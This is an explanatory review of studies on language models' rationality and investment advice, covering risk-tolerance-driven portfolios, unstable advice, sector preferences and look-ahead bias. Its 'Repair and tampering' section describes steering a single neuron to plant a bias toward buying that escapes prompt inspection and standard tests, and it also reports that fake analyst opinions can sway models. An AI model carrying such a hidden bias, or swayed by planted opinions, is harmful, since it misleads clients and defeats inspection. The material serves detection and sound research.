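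Within each model family, the large models gave the rational answer to belief questions 24 percentage points more often than the small ones, and 41 points more often than the older ones. On preference questions, they gave it 33 points less often than the small models and 23 points less often than the older ones. Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more about statistics, while training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like, has made their answers reflect human tastes. The study did not test either explanation.

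The preference result is based on only six questions, and the comparison by model size is shaky for OpenAI. The researchers treat GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-4 on a common test of general knowledge.

The scoring also assumes a particular attitude to risk. A model that took the gamble in both parts of the $1,500 question would be consistent, but Bini and colleagues would not count its answers as rational, because they score the cautious choices as correct. In STEER, the correct answers are those of a risk-neutral agent.

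Two further experiments are closer to finance. In the first, models saw a chart of 40 past values of a random series and forecast the next ones. The series tends to return to its average, and its persistence is the share of today's deviation that carries over to the next period. If persistence is 0.2 and today's value is 50 above average, the best forecast for the next period is 10 above. A forecaster who thinks persistence is 0.6 will forecast 30 above. The smaller models overestimated persistence, as people do, while the large ones estimated it fairly accurately. But the large models overestimated it too when they forecast five periods ahead, and when the researchers told them what kind of process had produced the data.

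In the second experiment, models saw price charts of 1,000 real US stocks and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. People tend to invest more when the days that stand out on the chart are good ones. Bini and colleagues report that larger models behaved more like people in this respect than smaller ones did. In their estimates, however, the larger GPT and Gemini models still invested slightly less in such stocks, other things equal, and only the larger Claude model invested more.

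### Telling a model to be rational

As a simple remedy, Bini and colleagues began the prompt with a sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs, though the second gain is only weakly significant. Telling the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share of rational answers on preferences by 3.9 points.

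More detailed instructions did not improve on that one sentence. A four-step procedure for computing expected utility produced no reliable gain. A summary of the best-known human errors about risk, with an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers by 29 points compared with the one-sentence prompt and raised human-like ones by 20. This suggests that a developer who wrote a long warning about investor psychology into an agent's instructions could make the agent behave more like the investors in the warning.

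### A wider test, and agents told to be experts

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader benchmark, covering psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and group behaviour, and compares models with published human results. The better models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5, beat people on several reasoning tests and resisted most of the decision-making biases, but people did better on inductive, deductive and causal reasoning.

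Some of the scores come from questionnaires in which the model describes itself. Every model rated itself as a more rational decision-maker than people rate themselves. Most, especially the newer ones, also described themselves as avoidant, dependent and spontaneous, which is hard to reconcile with rating themselves as more rational. Models rated risks to health and morality as far more serious than people did, but were often less cautious than people when asked which risks they would take. So a model that warns sternly about an investment may still recommend it.

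Zhou and colleagues also define rationality differently in different parts of their benchmark. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, and the benchmark gives points for betrayal. When the game repeats without end, it gives points for a high joint payoff, which the players reach by cooperating. Most models scored below people on the game-theory tests and above them on the cooperative ones. A tendency to cooperate could help explain both results.

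A firm that builds an investment or medical agent will usually want it to act as a specialist. Wen (2025) reports in *Economic Rationality under Specialization* that telling a model to do so makes its choices much less consistent. Wen built agents on OpenAI's o1-mini and ran each through a version of the budget task 100 times. The agent told to act as an economist had 100 GARP violations and an average CCEI of 0.30, and the biotechnology expert had 88 violations and a CCEI of 0.13.

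This is weak evidence, partly because Wen only changed the model's instructions and did not train it in any speciality. Two basic agents without a speciality had 99 and 70 violations, so expertise can't be the main cause of the violations, although these agents had much higher CCEI scores, at 0.92 and 0.85. For the general model, Wen uses the GPT-3.5 Turbo tested by Chen and colleagues and gives its CCEI as 0.873, but it scored at least 0.997 on their standard task. A score of 0.13 means that every budget would have to be cut by 87% to remove the contradictions. Misread prices or a scoring error could explain such a low score as easily as a narrow professional outlook.

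### From the laboratory to a client

Of the laboratory findings, the effects of wording probably carry over best to real advice. Chen and colleagues lowered GPT's scores by inverting the way a price was stated, and clients meet the same change whenever one website quotes dollars per euro and another quotes euros per dollar. A current model may well handle both. But a high score under one wording did not rule out a low score under the other, so a developer has to test several wordings.

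High scores carry over less well to advising, because the tasks leave out most of an adviser's work. They give the model every option and, in most questions about risk, every probability. The model also chooses for itself rather than for a client. Chen and colleagues asked for the solutions "that you like most", and Bini and colleagues told the model that the money was its own. Raman and colleagues add that a real problem may require several abilities at once and involve much more context than their questions.

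The answer format can have the opposite effect, making a model look worse than it would in conversation. Bini and colleagues required the model to state its choice first and then explain it in under 50 words. STEER's results suggest that this order matters a great deal.

Bini and colleagues took their questions from some of the most cited papers in psychology, and Zhou and colleagues warn that models may have seen such tests in training and simply recall the answers. Recall could even produce the split between beliefs and preferences, because textbooks explain the right answers to the famous probability puzzles, whereas the famous preference questions are known for what people choose. A larger model that remembered more of both would answer the puzzles more accurately and the preference questions more like a person.

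The forecasting experiment suggests that memory alone does not explain the results, because the researchers generated new series and the large models still forecast the next value well. The random prices in the budget task also guard against memorized answers. Testers could add similar protection to questions about preferences by changing the amounts, the odds and the story each time.

The sample sizes look larger than they are. Bini and colleagues treat each of a model's 100 answers as a separate participant, but in many cases all 100 were the same. Such repetition shows that the answer is stable for that exact question, but it provides less information than a survey of 100 different people would. A tester who wants to learn how the model would treat the next client would do better to ask 100 different questions once each.

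## Investment portfolios that follow one answer on a questionnaire

Ross and Lo tested investment advice by giving each model 1,000 invented clients. They measured which facts about the client the portfolios depended on, without judging whether each portfolio was right. They then compared the result with suitability, the legal standard that investment advice must fit the client's whole situation.

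### Willingness and capacity

To meet the standard, an adviser has to assess how much risk the client wants to take (her willingness) and how much she can afford to take (her capacity). Capacity depends on her income, her savings, how long she can leave the money invested and how soon she may need cash.

Suppose two clients each have £40,000 to invest, and both describe themselves as aggressive investors. The first is 30, has a steady salary and separate emergency savings, and is investing for retirement. The second is 58, has an irregular income and no other savings, and must repay a £30,000 loan in two years. An adviser puts 90% of each client's money into shares, which then fall by 40%. Each client loses £14,400 and has £25,600 left. The first can wait for a recovery, but the second has to sell at the low price to repay the loan and is still £4,400 short.

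The second client's income may not cover the gap, she has fewer working years left to rebuild her savings, and without other cash she can't avoid selling. If the loan were due in 15 years, the same portfolio might be reasonable. An adviser therefore has to consider these facts together, but the word "aggressive" doesn't convey any of them.

Firms usually collect this information with a questionnaire. Robo-advisers, online services that manage portfolios with little human involvement, use the answers to put each client into a risk category with a standard portfolio. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes this process and the European rules on how firms must ask about both tolerance and capacity. A typical form, used in *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), has two questions about the time horizon and five about the client's view of her risk tolerance.

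### A thousand invented clients

Among real people, age, income and savings tend to be correlated. If a model recommended fewer shares to older clients, a researcher could not easily tell whether it was responding to their age or their wealth. Ross and Lo avoided this problem with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the clients across the full range of each trait while keeping the traits nearly unrelated. The correlations between age, income and savings were all below 0.07.

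The clients were between 25 and 75 years old, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000 and savings from nothing to about $8 million. Their profiles also covered debts, dependants, investment experience, education, marital status, how long they planned to invest, and one of four labels for risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. Because these traits were unrelated to one another, some clients were implausible, such as a 75-year-old who planned to invest for more than 30 years.

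Ross and Lo tested GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 (Nano, Mini and GPT-5.4 itself). They asked each model to build a portfolio from 20 products, including savings accounts, government bonds, index funds, gold and cryptocurrency, and to explain its choices. They ran each model without tools and again with an instruction to search the web for interest rates, market performance and economic conditions. They made the search compulsory because, when they only offered or encouraged it, the model used it for fewer than 1% of clients.

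### Working out which facts mattered

A model's explanation of its portfolio may not show what determined the portfolio, so Ross and Lo trained surrogate models, which are simpler statistical models that use a client's traits to predict what the language model will recommend. They grouped the 20 products into seven asset classes and fitted a separate surrogate to each. For each class, they tried a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a ridge regression, which adds up weighted traits, and kept whichever predicted better for clients left out of the training.

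They then calculated each trait's share of the surrogate's predictive weight, with the shares adding up to 1. The feature-concentration score is the sum of the squared shares:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … = Σs²

If risk tolerance carries 80% of the weight and four other traits carry 5% each, the score is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. If five traits carry 20% each, the score is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, the lowest possible with five traits. A score of 1 would mean that one trait carried all the weight.

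The score is informative only if the surrogate predicts well. Ross and Lo measure this with R², the share of the variation in the model's recommendations that the surrogate can predict. They identify heuristic collapse when both R² and FC are high. If R² is low, the model may be using the traits in a way the surrogate has missed.

### What drove the portfolios

For GPT-4o's allocation to shares, R² was 0.88 and FC was 0.78. Risk tolerance carried 88.2% of the weight, which accounts for almost all of the FC score (0.882² ≈ 0.78). The table shows the leading trait and its share of the weight for four asset classes, without web search.

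| | Shares | Bonds | Cash and savings | Tax-advantaged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | risk tolerance, 88% | risk tolerance, 74% | risk tolerance, 82% | education goal, 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | risk tolerance, 69% | risk tolerance, 58% | risk tolerance, 37% | education goal, 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | risk tolerance, 54% | risk tolerance, 39% | risk tolerance, 23% | education goal, 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | risk tolerance, 55% | risk tolerance, 52% | liquid assets, 30% | education goal, 73% |

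Ross and Lo report that risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight across most models, although their detailed results for shares go as low as 54%. The models recommended shares to aggressive clients and bonds to conservative ones. Age and time horizon mattered much less, and income hardly at all. GPT-5.4 used the traits more evenly, and its cash recommendations depended most on how much cash and easily sold assets the client already had, as one would hope.

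A high score can be reasonable, however. The 20 products include a college savings plan, which is of little use to a client who isn't saving for anyone's education. It makes sense for an education goal to decide who gets one, so GPT-4o's score of 0.70 for tax-advantaged accounts is not a concern. The score for shares is worrying because a client's capacity for risk should also affect how many shares she holds.

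Some of the missing sensitivity may come from rounding, because a model that works in steps of five percentage points can't make a two-point adjustment for a client's debts. Without web search, between 89% and 100% of the percentages in the portfolios were multiples of 5.

### Web search and the explanations

Web search made the portfolios more diversified. Ross and Lo scored each portfolio by summing the squares of its holdings' shares, so a lower score means the money is spread more widely. GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, roughly equivalent to going from five equal holdings to eight. GPT-5.4's fell only slightly, from 0.17 to 0.16.

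But searching also made different clients' portfolios more alike in all three GPT-5.4 models. To compare two portfolios, Ross and Lo take the smaller of the two percentages for each product, add these up and divide by the sum of the larger ones. Two clients with half their money in the same products would score 50/150, or 0.33. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.36 to 0.43, equivalent to going from about 53% to 60% of the money in common. Ross and Lo suggest that the searches led the models to the same set of current products.

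GPT-4o's portfolios were the least alike, with an average similarity of 0.26, even though it depended most on risk tolerance. Four risk labels can produce four very different portfolios, and arbitrary choices between similar funds add more variety. Differences between clients' portfolios are therefore poor evidence that a model has accounted for each client's circumstances.

Searching reduced GPT-4o's dependence on a single trait, measured by FC, by 65% for cash and 45% for tax-advantaged accounts. Ross and Lo's text gives a 16% increase for shares, but this looks like a sign error because their appendix shows the weight on risk tolerance falling from 88.2% to 80.8%, which would lower the score by about 16%. Risk tolerance remained dominant either way.

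With web search, the explanations became more personal in some cases while the portfolios became less so. Ross and Lo had two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare explanations written with and without search. For the GPT-5.4 models, the judges noted that the explanations written with search contained more about clients' debts, cash needs and taxes. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* compares leading models across 21 countries and describes a similar gap. The explanations mentioned local circumstances, but the advice was nearly the same everywhere, and the models failed to account for a household's balance sheet even when the prompt included it. Clients may reasonably assume that details discussed in an explanation, such as a mortgage, affected their portfolios.

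### Whether one input could be enough

No one knows the correct portfolio for any of the 1,000 clients, because reasonable advisers disagree about future returns and how to balance risk against them. Ross and Lo accept this and argue only that, whatever the correct rule for choosing portfolios is, a single client trait should not come close to reproducing it.

The simplest version of portfolio theory partly supports what the models do, because it treats an investor's risk aversion as the only personal fact that determines how she should divide her money between shares and safe assets. But the theory leaves out her wages, her debts and when she needs the money. It also requires her actual risk aversion, which a label she picks for herself measures only roughly.

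Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and found that the models could generally give suitable advice, with past performance on a par with professionally managed portfolios. According to Ross and Lo, these models also relied on stated risk tolerance, and Fieberg and colleagues considered this broadly appropriate. The profiles differed in risk preference, home country, interest in sustainable investment, gender and experience, but not in age, income or debts, so the study could not test whether the models use those facts. In an earlier paper, *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich also judged GPT-4's portfolios suitable but found them "rather insensitive to the investment horizon".

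Ross and Lo's results come from one company's models, so other models may behave differently. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 invented investors, asking each model about each investor five times. The models chose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares. Risk tolerance and time horizon had by far the strongest effects, but the goal, income, age and family situation also affected all three models' choices. Raising an investor's income from $50,000 to $300,000 multiplied the odds of a riskier recommendation by 10 for GPT 5.5 and by nearly 3 for Claude.

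So the newer models do not rely on risk tolerance alone. This weakens the case for heuristic collapse as a general description, though the two studies are hard to compare because one offered 20 products and the other only three portfolios. Horizon and income may also have a detectable effect that is too small to make the advice suitable. In parts of the data, the models always gave the 30% portfolio to clients described as conservative, regardless of horizon or income.

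The three models also disagreed on 27% of the investors. GPT 5.5 and Gemini were more cautious with money for education than with money for retirement, while Claude was the opposite. A client's choice of chatbot could therefore affect the advice she gets as much as some facts about her do.

Invented profiles make it easier to isolate causes, but they are little help in estimating how often real clients get unsuitable advice. Both studies gave the models a tidy list of facts, while a real user might mention only their age and the amount they want to invest. MIT Sloan reports that the advice also varies with the user's gender and how they write the prompt.

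### The same person asked twice

If one answer largely determines the portfolio, the advice can only be as stable as that answer. Households in the US Survey of Consumer Finances reported in 2007, and again in 2009, how much financial risk they were willing to take, choosing from four answers that ranged from "substantial" risks to none. Of the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times, 41% gave a different answer the second time.

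Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used these answers to test seven models from five companies in October 2026. They selected 800 households with at least $5,000 in financial assets. Each model received a household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets as of 2007, along with one of the two answers about risk, and recommended what percentage of the financial assets to hold in stocks. Only the risk answer differed between the two prompts, so any change in the recommendation beyond the model's ordinary random variation had to come from that answer.

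The table gives the average change in the recommended percentage, in percentage points. The last column shows how much the advice changed when the researchers ran the same prompt again, which they did for the first 200 households.

| | All households | Households whose answer changed | Identical prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
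| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

One sample profile describes a 46-year-old with $37,000 in financial assets. For her, a change of 32 percentage points would move about $12,000 into or out of stocks.

The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people may really have changed their minds. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 171 people from a study in Basel and Berlin, who had rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The advice still changed by 11 to 18 points on average. However, these profiles contained little besides the rating, so a change in the rating could be expected to affect the advice more.

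In a further test, the researchers described each of 100 households to each model eleven times, once with every rating from 0 to 10. The recommended share of stocks was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at a rating of 10 than at 0. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, regardless of age or wealth. Age mattered more at a rating of 10, where the models recommended an average of 85% in stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over.

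That difference helps explain why younger people got the least stable advice. In the main test, the average change was 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' advice moved further when they did.

### How far the advice should move

Some movement is right, because a new answer may reflect a new attitude. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treat each answer as the client's true attitude plus random error. The share of a change in the answer that should count is then

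λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, estimated by the correlation between people's first and second answers (0.47). R² is now the share of the variation in the answers that age, wealth and the other facts can predict (0.21). This gives λ = 0.26 / 0.79, or about 0.33, so when a client's answer rises by one level, the best estimate of her attitude should rise by only a third of a level. GPT-6.1 Sol's advice moved by about 27 points per level, but would move by about 9 with this discount.

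To apply the formula, the researchers needed to know how each model would respond to an answer it could fully trust, so they added a note saying people almost always repeat their answer to this question. Five of the seven models responded to the risk answer about as strongly without the note as with it, which suggests that they already treat the answer as very reliable. On this basis, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have.

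This estimate is less certain than the measured changes. A model might have ignored the note, and some of the changed answers may have been sincere, which would make the true reliability higher than 0.47. If it were 0.8, six models would still overreact by 30–50%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right. The researchers say they know of no repeat test of a single question with reliability that high. The study also didn't track what happened to anyone's money, so it doesn't show whether the instability harmed investors.

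### Robo-advisers and human advisers

Any adviser who ties the portfolio closely to one answer will have the same problem, and many robo-advisers are vulnerable to it. *Agentic AI* cites research finding that robo-advisers' methods for turning answers into portfolios were opaque and differed more than portfolio theory could explain.

Human advisers seem to depend less than language models on the client's stated risk tolerance. Bakshi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model responded to it about three times as strongly as professional and lay advisers did. *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*, by Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, reports an experiment in which professionals and lay people both took account of the investor's characteristics broadly as portfolio theory recommends, but their own characteristics and investments also affected their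 advice.

King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports a comparison of 190 professional advisers and nine models. All of them chose from seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the AI set-ups recommended less risk than the professionals and responded less to differences between clients, although one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of human recommendations. The professionals tended to project their own preferences onto clients, especially when recommending riskier portfolios. The advisers completed the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, years before the models were run, according to a draft of the study, *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025).

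The researchers estimated that £100,000 would grow over 20 years to about £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious AI set-up. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to £190,300. A client could therefore lose about as much by paying for better-tailored advice as by following an overcautious model, assuming the AI is free.

### Making the advice steadier

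A developer could warn the model that answers about risk are unreliable. When Bakshi and colleagues tried this, the average change in advice fell by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models. But the models gave more weight to age and moved their recommendations towards the middle. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the average recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%.

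This might register as an improvement on Ross and Lo's concentration score, because the weight is less concentrated on one trait, but it is worse advice for a client who meant what she said. It is up to her to say how willing she is to take risks, and her age can't show that she was mistaken. Spreading the weight more evenly across traits is therefore not enough to make a model's advice suitable.

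Asking the client worked better. In a scripted test with 200 households, the models saw a previous answer and a new one that differed by one level. When they gave advice immediately, it moved by an average of 33.5 points. In another version, the adviser first asked whether the change was deliberate. The advice then moved by only 1.9 points if the client replied that she had misunderstood the statements and her earlier answer still held, and by 36.8 points if she confirmed the change.

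The researchers wrote both the question and the clear replies, so the test doesn't show whether a model would ask without being told to, or how it would respond to a client who wasn't sure. The test also requires a record of the client's earlier answer. For a new client, Bakshi and colleagues suggest averaging the answers to several questions about risk. They calculate that using three equally good questions would raise the reliability from 0.47 to 0.73, but they have not tested such a questionnaire with the models. They did try adding answers to three questions about specific investments, which mostly made the advice more cautious.

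## Built-in preferences for some companies and sectors

In the portfolio tests, models decided how much of a client's money to put into shares, based mostly on her stated risk tolerance. A model may also have to choose which shares to buy. It should base that choice on the evidence about each company, but its training text also contained years of writing about the same companies. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models lean towards some companies when the evidence is balanced.

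### Equal evidence on both sides

The researchers used 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for five years. They used a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell each company's shares. Each reason came with a predicted price change of exactly 5%. For the oil producer Diamondback Energy, one reason to buy was a joint venture that would lower its water-handling costs, and one reason to sell was poor geology on newly acquired land.

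Six other models then read the same number of reasons on each side and had to answer "buy" or "sell", with no option to hold. Each model decided ten times per company, with the reasons in a new random order each time, and the researchers ran the whole procedure three times. Their bias score is

bias = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

A score of 0 means the model made equal numbers of buy and sell decisions, and 1 means it always bought. A model that bought 75% of the time would score 0.5. Because the reasons to buy and sell cancel out, any consistent bias toward buying or selling must come from the model or the prompt's framing.

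The table shows scores for three of the 11 sectors and for the largest 25% and smallest 25% of the companies. Consumer defensive companies sell everyday goods such as food.

| | Technology | Financial services | Consumer defensive | Largest companies | Smallest companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
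| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Mistral Small | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.13 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

Five of the six models favoured technology most, while Llama scored slightly higher on energy (0.93) than on technology. DeepSeek-V3 bought technology shares about 96% of the time. GPT-4.1 was the closest to balance, but it still bought technology shares 57% of the time and consumer defensive shares only 38%. The smallest companies in the test all belong to the S&P 500, so it doesn't cover small firms.

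To test for a preferred investing style, the researchers paired a momentum argument (a recent price trend will continue) with a contrarian one (the trend will reverse). Each type of argument supported buying as often as selling. All six models sided with the contrarian argument more often, Qwen by the widest margin and Gemini by a very small one.

### What equal evidence should do to a belief

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief:

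odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose each reason to buy is twice as likely to appear if the share is about to rise, and each reason to sell is twice as likely to appear if it is about to fall. Two reasons to buy and two reasons to sell multiply the odds of a rise by 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 1, so an analyst who thought a rise had a 50% chance should still think so. If she now confidently expects a rise, she has updated her belief incorrectly.

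But an analyst who started at 80% should also finish at 80% after seeing balanced evidence, so a model's preference can come from its starting belief rather than from how it updates. The models' written reasons suggest that they update incorrectly at least some of the time. In the published Diamondback example, the model listed two 5% gains and two 5% falls, then called the net effect positive. An analyst with a strong starting belief might still recommend buying, but she would have no reason to describe that evidence as favourable.

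### Adding contrary evidence

Lee and colleagues next gave each model more reasons against its preference than for it, for example three to sell and two to buy. This evidence would lower the neutral analyst's estimate from 50% to 33%, so she should sell. The estimate of the analyst who started at 80% would fall only to 67%, so she could reasonably still buy.

When all the evidence went against their preference, the models reversed their choice almost every time. When the prompt also included supporting evidence, they reversed much less often, even though the opposing reasons always outnumbered the supporting ones. Llama and DeepSeek, which had the strongest preferences, were among the least likely to reverse. In one example, a model was given one reason to buy shares in Halliburton, an oil services company, and two equally strong reasons to sell. It recommended buying and described the outlook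 as "net positive".

The researchers also made the contrary evidence stronger while keeping the number of pieces of evidence on each side equal. With a 5% change predicted on the preferred side and 15% on the other, most models reversed in fewer than 60% of trials. To justify staying with the preferred investing style on those figures, an investor would have to think it more than three times as likely to be right as the alternative, since 0.75 × 5 = 0.25 × 15.

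Lee and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. A model's confidence is a poor guide to this bias. DeepSeek-V3's confidence in its choices was very high when the evidence was balanced and much lower when most of the evidence went against its preference.

Models can also defer too easily to opinions in the material they read. *Fin-Bias* (2026) reports that their recommendations moved much closer to an analyst's rating when the report they read included it, and that even fake opinions could sway them. An investment firm therefore has to test for this deference as well as for built-in preferences.

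*Your AI, Not Your View* used a single model to write all its evidence, and it tested only models from 2025 or earlier. The paper warns that models trained to reason at length may notice when one side has more evidence and so avoid the conflict that the test is meant to create. The scores also depend on the set-up. A later study used the same method with some changes, including alternating the order of "buy" and "sell" in the instructions. Llama 4 Scout's overall score fell from about 0.86 to 0.62, and Mistral Small's fell from about 0.16 to almost zero.

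### Moving the lean with one neuron

The later study, *Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), changed a model's overall lean toward buying or selling by altering a single neuron. A neuron here is one of the thousands of numbers that each layer of the network computes for every piece of text. The researchers looked for neurons that strongly affected the choice between buying and selling. They used half the companies to work out how far to shift each one, checked the result on the other half, and kept the neuron that gave the most accurate control. They then added a fixed amount to that neuron at every step while the model ran, without changing the prompt or the model's stored weights.

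They tested five models whose weights are public. Three needed a correction:

| | Bias before | Bias after | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.575 | −0.010 | 29.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.623 | −0.026 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.095 | 0.010 | 21.1% |

Gemma 4 12B and Mistral Small were already close to zero. Qwen went from buying 79% of the time to about half the time. DeepSeek's share of buys fell by only about four percentage points, but a fifth of its decisions changed, so most of those changes must have cancelled out. The correction made DeepSeek neutral on average but also changed its advice on individual companies.

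A model could also reach a neutral score by ignoring the evidence. To rule this out, Park and colleagues varied the mix from all negative to all positive and fitted the bias score π with

π = tanh(k(x − δ))

where x is the balance of positive over negative evidence, k is how strongly the model responds to it, and δ is the balance at which it buys and sells equally often. Rewritten in terms of the odds of buying, this becomes

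ln(odds) = −2kδ + 2kx

which has the same form as Bayes' rule, with a starting belief plus the weight of the evidence. For Qwen, the starting odds were about 3.5 to 1 in favour of buying before the correction and just under even afterwards. Its k rose slightly, from 1.81 to 1.98, so it responded to evidence at least as strongly as before. In this small model, then, the main fault was a skewed starting point, and the correction removed it.

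Shifting the neuron did little harm to the models' other abilities. On seven tests of general knowledge, mathematics, reading, finance and other skills, no score fell by more than 1.6 percentage points, and no decline was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The largest change was a gain of about 4 points on a truthfulness test when Qwen was set to lean towards selling.

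### Repair and tampering

Warning a model about its bias may not correct it. Park and colleagues gave each model a note that described its measured bias, or lack of one, and asked for even-handed judgement. Qwen's bias fell only to 0.49, Llama's overshot to −0.55, and Mistral, which had been balanced, bought every time. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) tested nine OpenAI models and also found that explaining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it. Rewriting the prompt by hand to present both positive and negative views worked best.

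Adjusting the neuron gives more precise control, but it changes only the general tendency to buy or sell. A model with an overall score of zero can still prefer technology companies to food companies. The right setting also depends on the task. Qwen was neutral at a shift of −11.44 in the buy-or-sell test, but at −34.42 as a research agent that searched company earnings calls before deciding.

That experiment also shows that a built-in preference can affect an agent's work as early as its search queries. The agent wrote queries, chose four passages to read, made a decision and wrote a short memo. With the neutral setting, emphasis on bad news rose by 88% in the queries, 41% in the passages it opened and 74% in the memo. A reviewer who checked the memo written without that setting against its sources could find every quotation accurate and still miss bad news that the agent had never looked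 for.

Anyone who controls the computer on which a model runs could use the same method to create a bias. At the extremes, Park and colleagues could make Qwen buy every time or almost never. A brokerage that earns money when clients buy shares could choose a milder setting. An inspector who read the prompt would find no sign of the bias. Standard tests would probably not reveal it either, since the models' scores fell only slightly, if at all, at settings that produced a bias of 0.3 in either direction. To detect it, the inspector would have to run the balanced-evidence test on the product that clients use.

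### Models that already know the outcome

Developers often judge a trading model by a backtest, which applies it to past data and calculates what it would have earned. Suppose a model trained on text up to 2025 reads the news of January 2018 and must decide whether to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia. The prompt contains nothing later than that month, but the model's training text includes years of articles about how Nvidia's shares later performed. If the model has memorized the outcomes of 40 out of 100 such decisions and guesses the other 60, it will get about 70 right, but if it were trading on future prices, it would have to guess all 100 and would get about 50 right.

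This is look-ahead bias, the use of information that did not exist at the time of the decision. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged this bias. They point out that web search can also cause it, because people edit old pages without changing the publication date, and search engines rank pages partly by links and clicks that came later.

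Memory inflates the results more for some models than for others. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text from before each test period with versions trained on later text. For DatedGPT itself, training on later text raised the average return of a test portfolio by about 17%. Returns also rose for a second family of models, but not for a third. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured how much memory contributed to Llama 3.3 70B's forecasts and found no significant effect for dates after the model's training data ended.

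Testing on later dates avoids the problem but provides little data, because new models have only a short record. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) instead tried to remove the effect of memory from the model's decisions. For each decision, they ran the model once with the financial data and once with a prompt that encouraged it to recall the outcome without any data. They then subtracted part of the second result from the first. For the most affected model, average returns in the 2010–2020 backtest fell by 67.1%. Results for 2025, which the models could not have memorised, changed little for the three larger models.

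The method subtracts more on dates when a model is unusually confident from memory alone. If the model is equally confident about a company on every date, Li and colleagues treat that confidence as a general opinion of the company. They consider such an opinion legitimate reasoning and try to leave it in place. Lee and colleagues would count much the same opinion as a bias.

### Preference or information

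A preference for large technology companies might reflect real knowledge about their prospects, and *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* offers some support for this. In tests on about 150 US companies, Qwen models were more confident about larger firms and less confident about riskier ones, and their rankings agreed best with the companies' fundamental financial data.

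However, a strong company is not necessarily a good investment, because buyers already pay more for its shares. Kong and colleagues add that training text contains more about well-known firms that survived than about those that failed. The 427 companies in the balanced-evidence test had all survived, so a model's preference for them might reflect hindsight.

To investigate these preferences, Park and colleagues removed the company's name and kept the evidence. Llama's bias fell from 0.62 to almost zero, which suggests that it came from associations with particular companies. Qwen's fell only from 0.58 to 0.40, so most of its bias was a general tendency to buy, not knowledge about the firms. Mistral's rose from about zero to 0.65, so removing a name can evidently change more than the information the model has about the company.

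Researchers can also supply information that a model may lack. Interactive Brokers describes a study in which ChatGPT was more optimistic than the Chinese model DeepSeek about Chinese companies. The gap disappeared for invented companies with balanced news coverage. ChatGPT's optimism came from missing information, and it also went away when the researchers showed the model negative reports from Chinese media.

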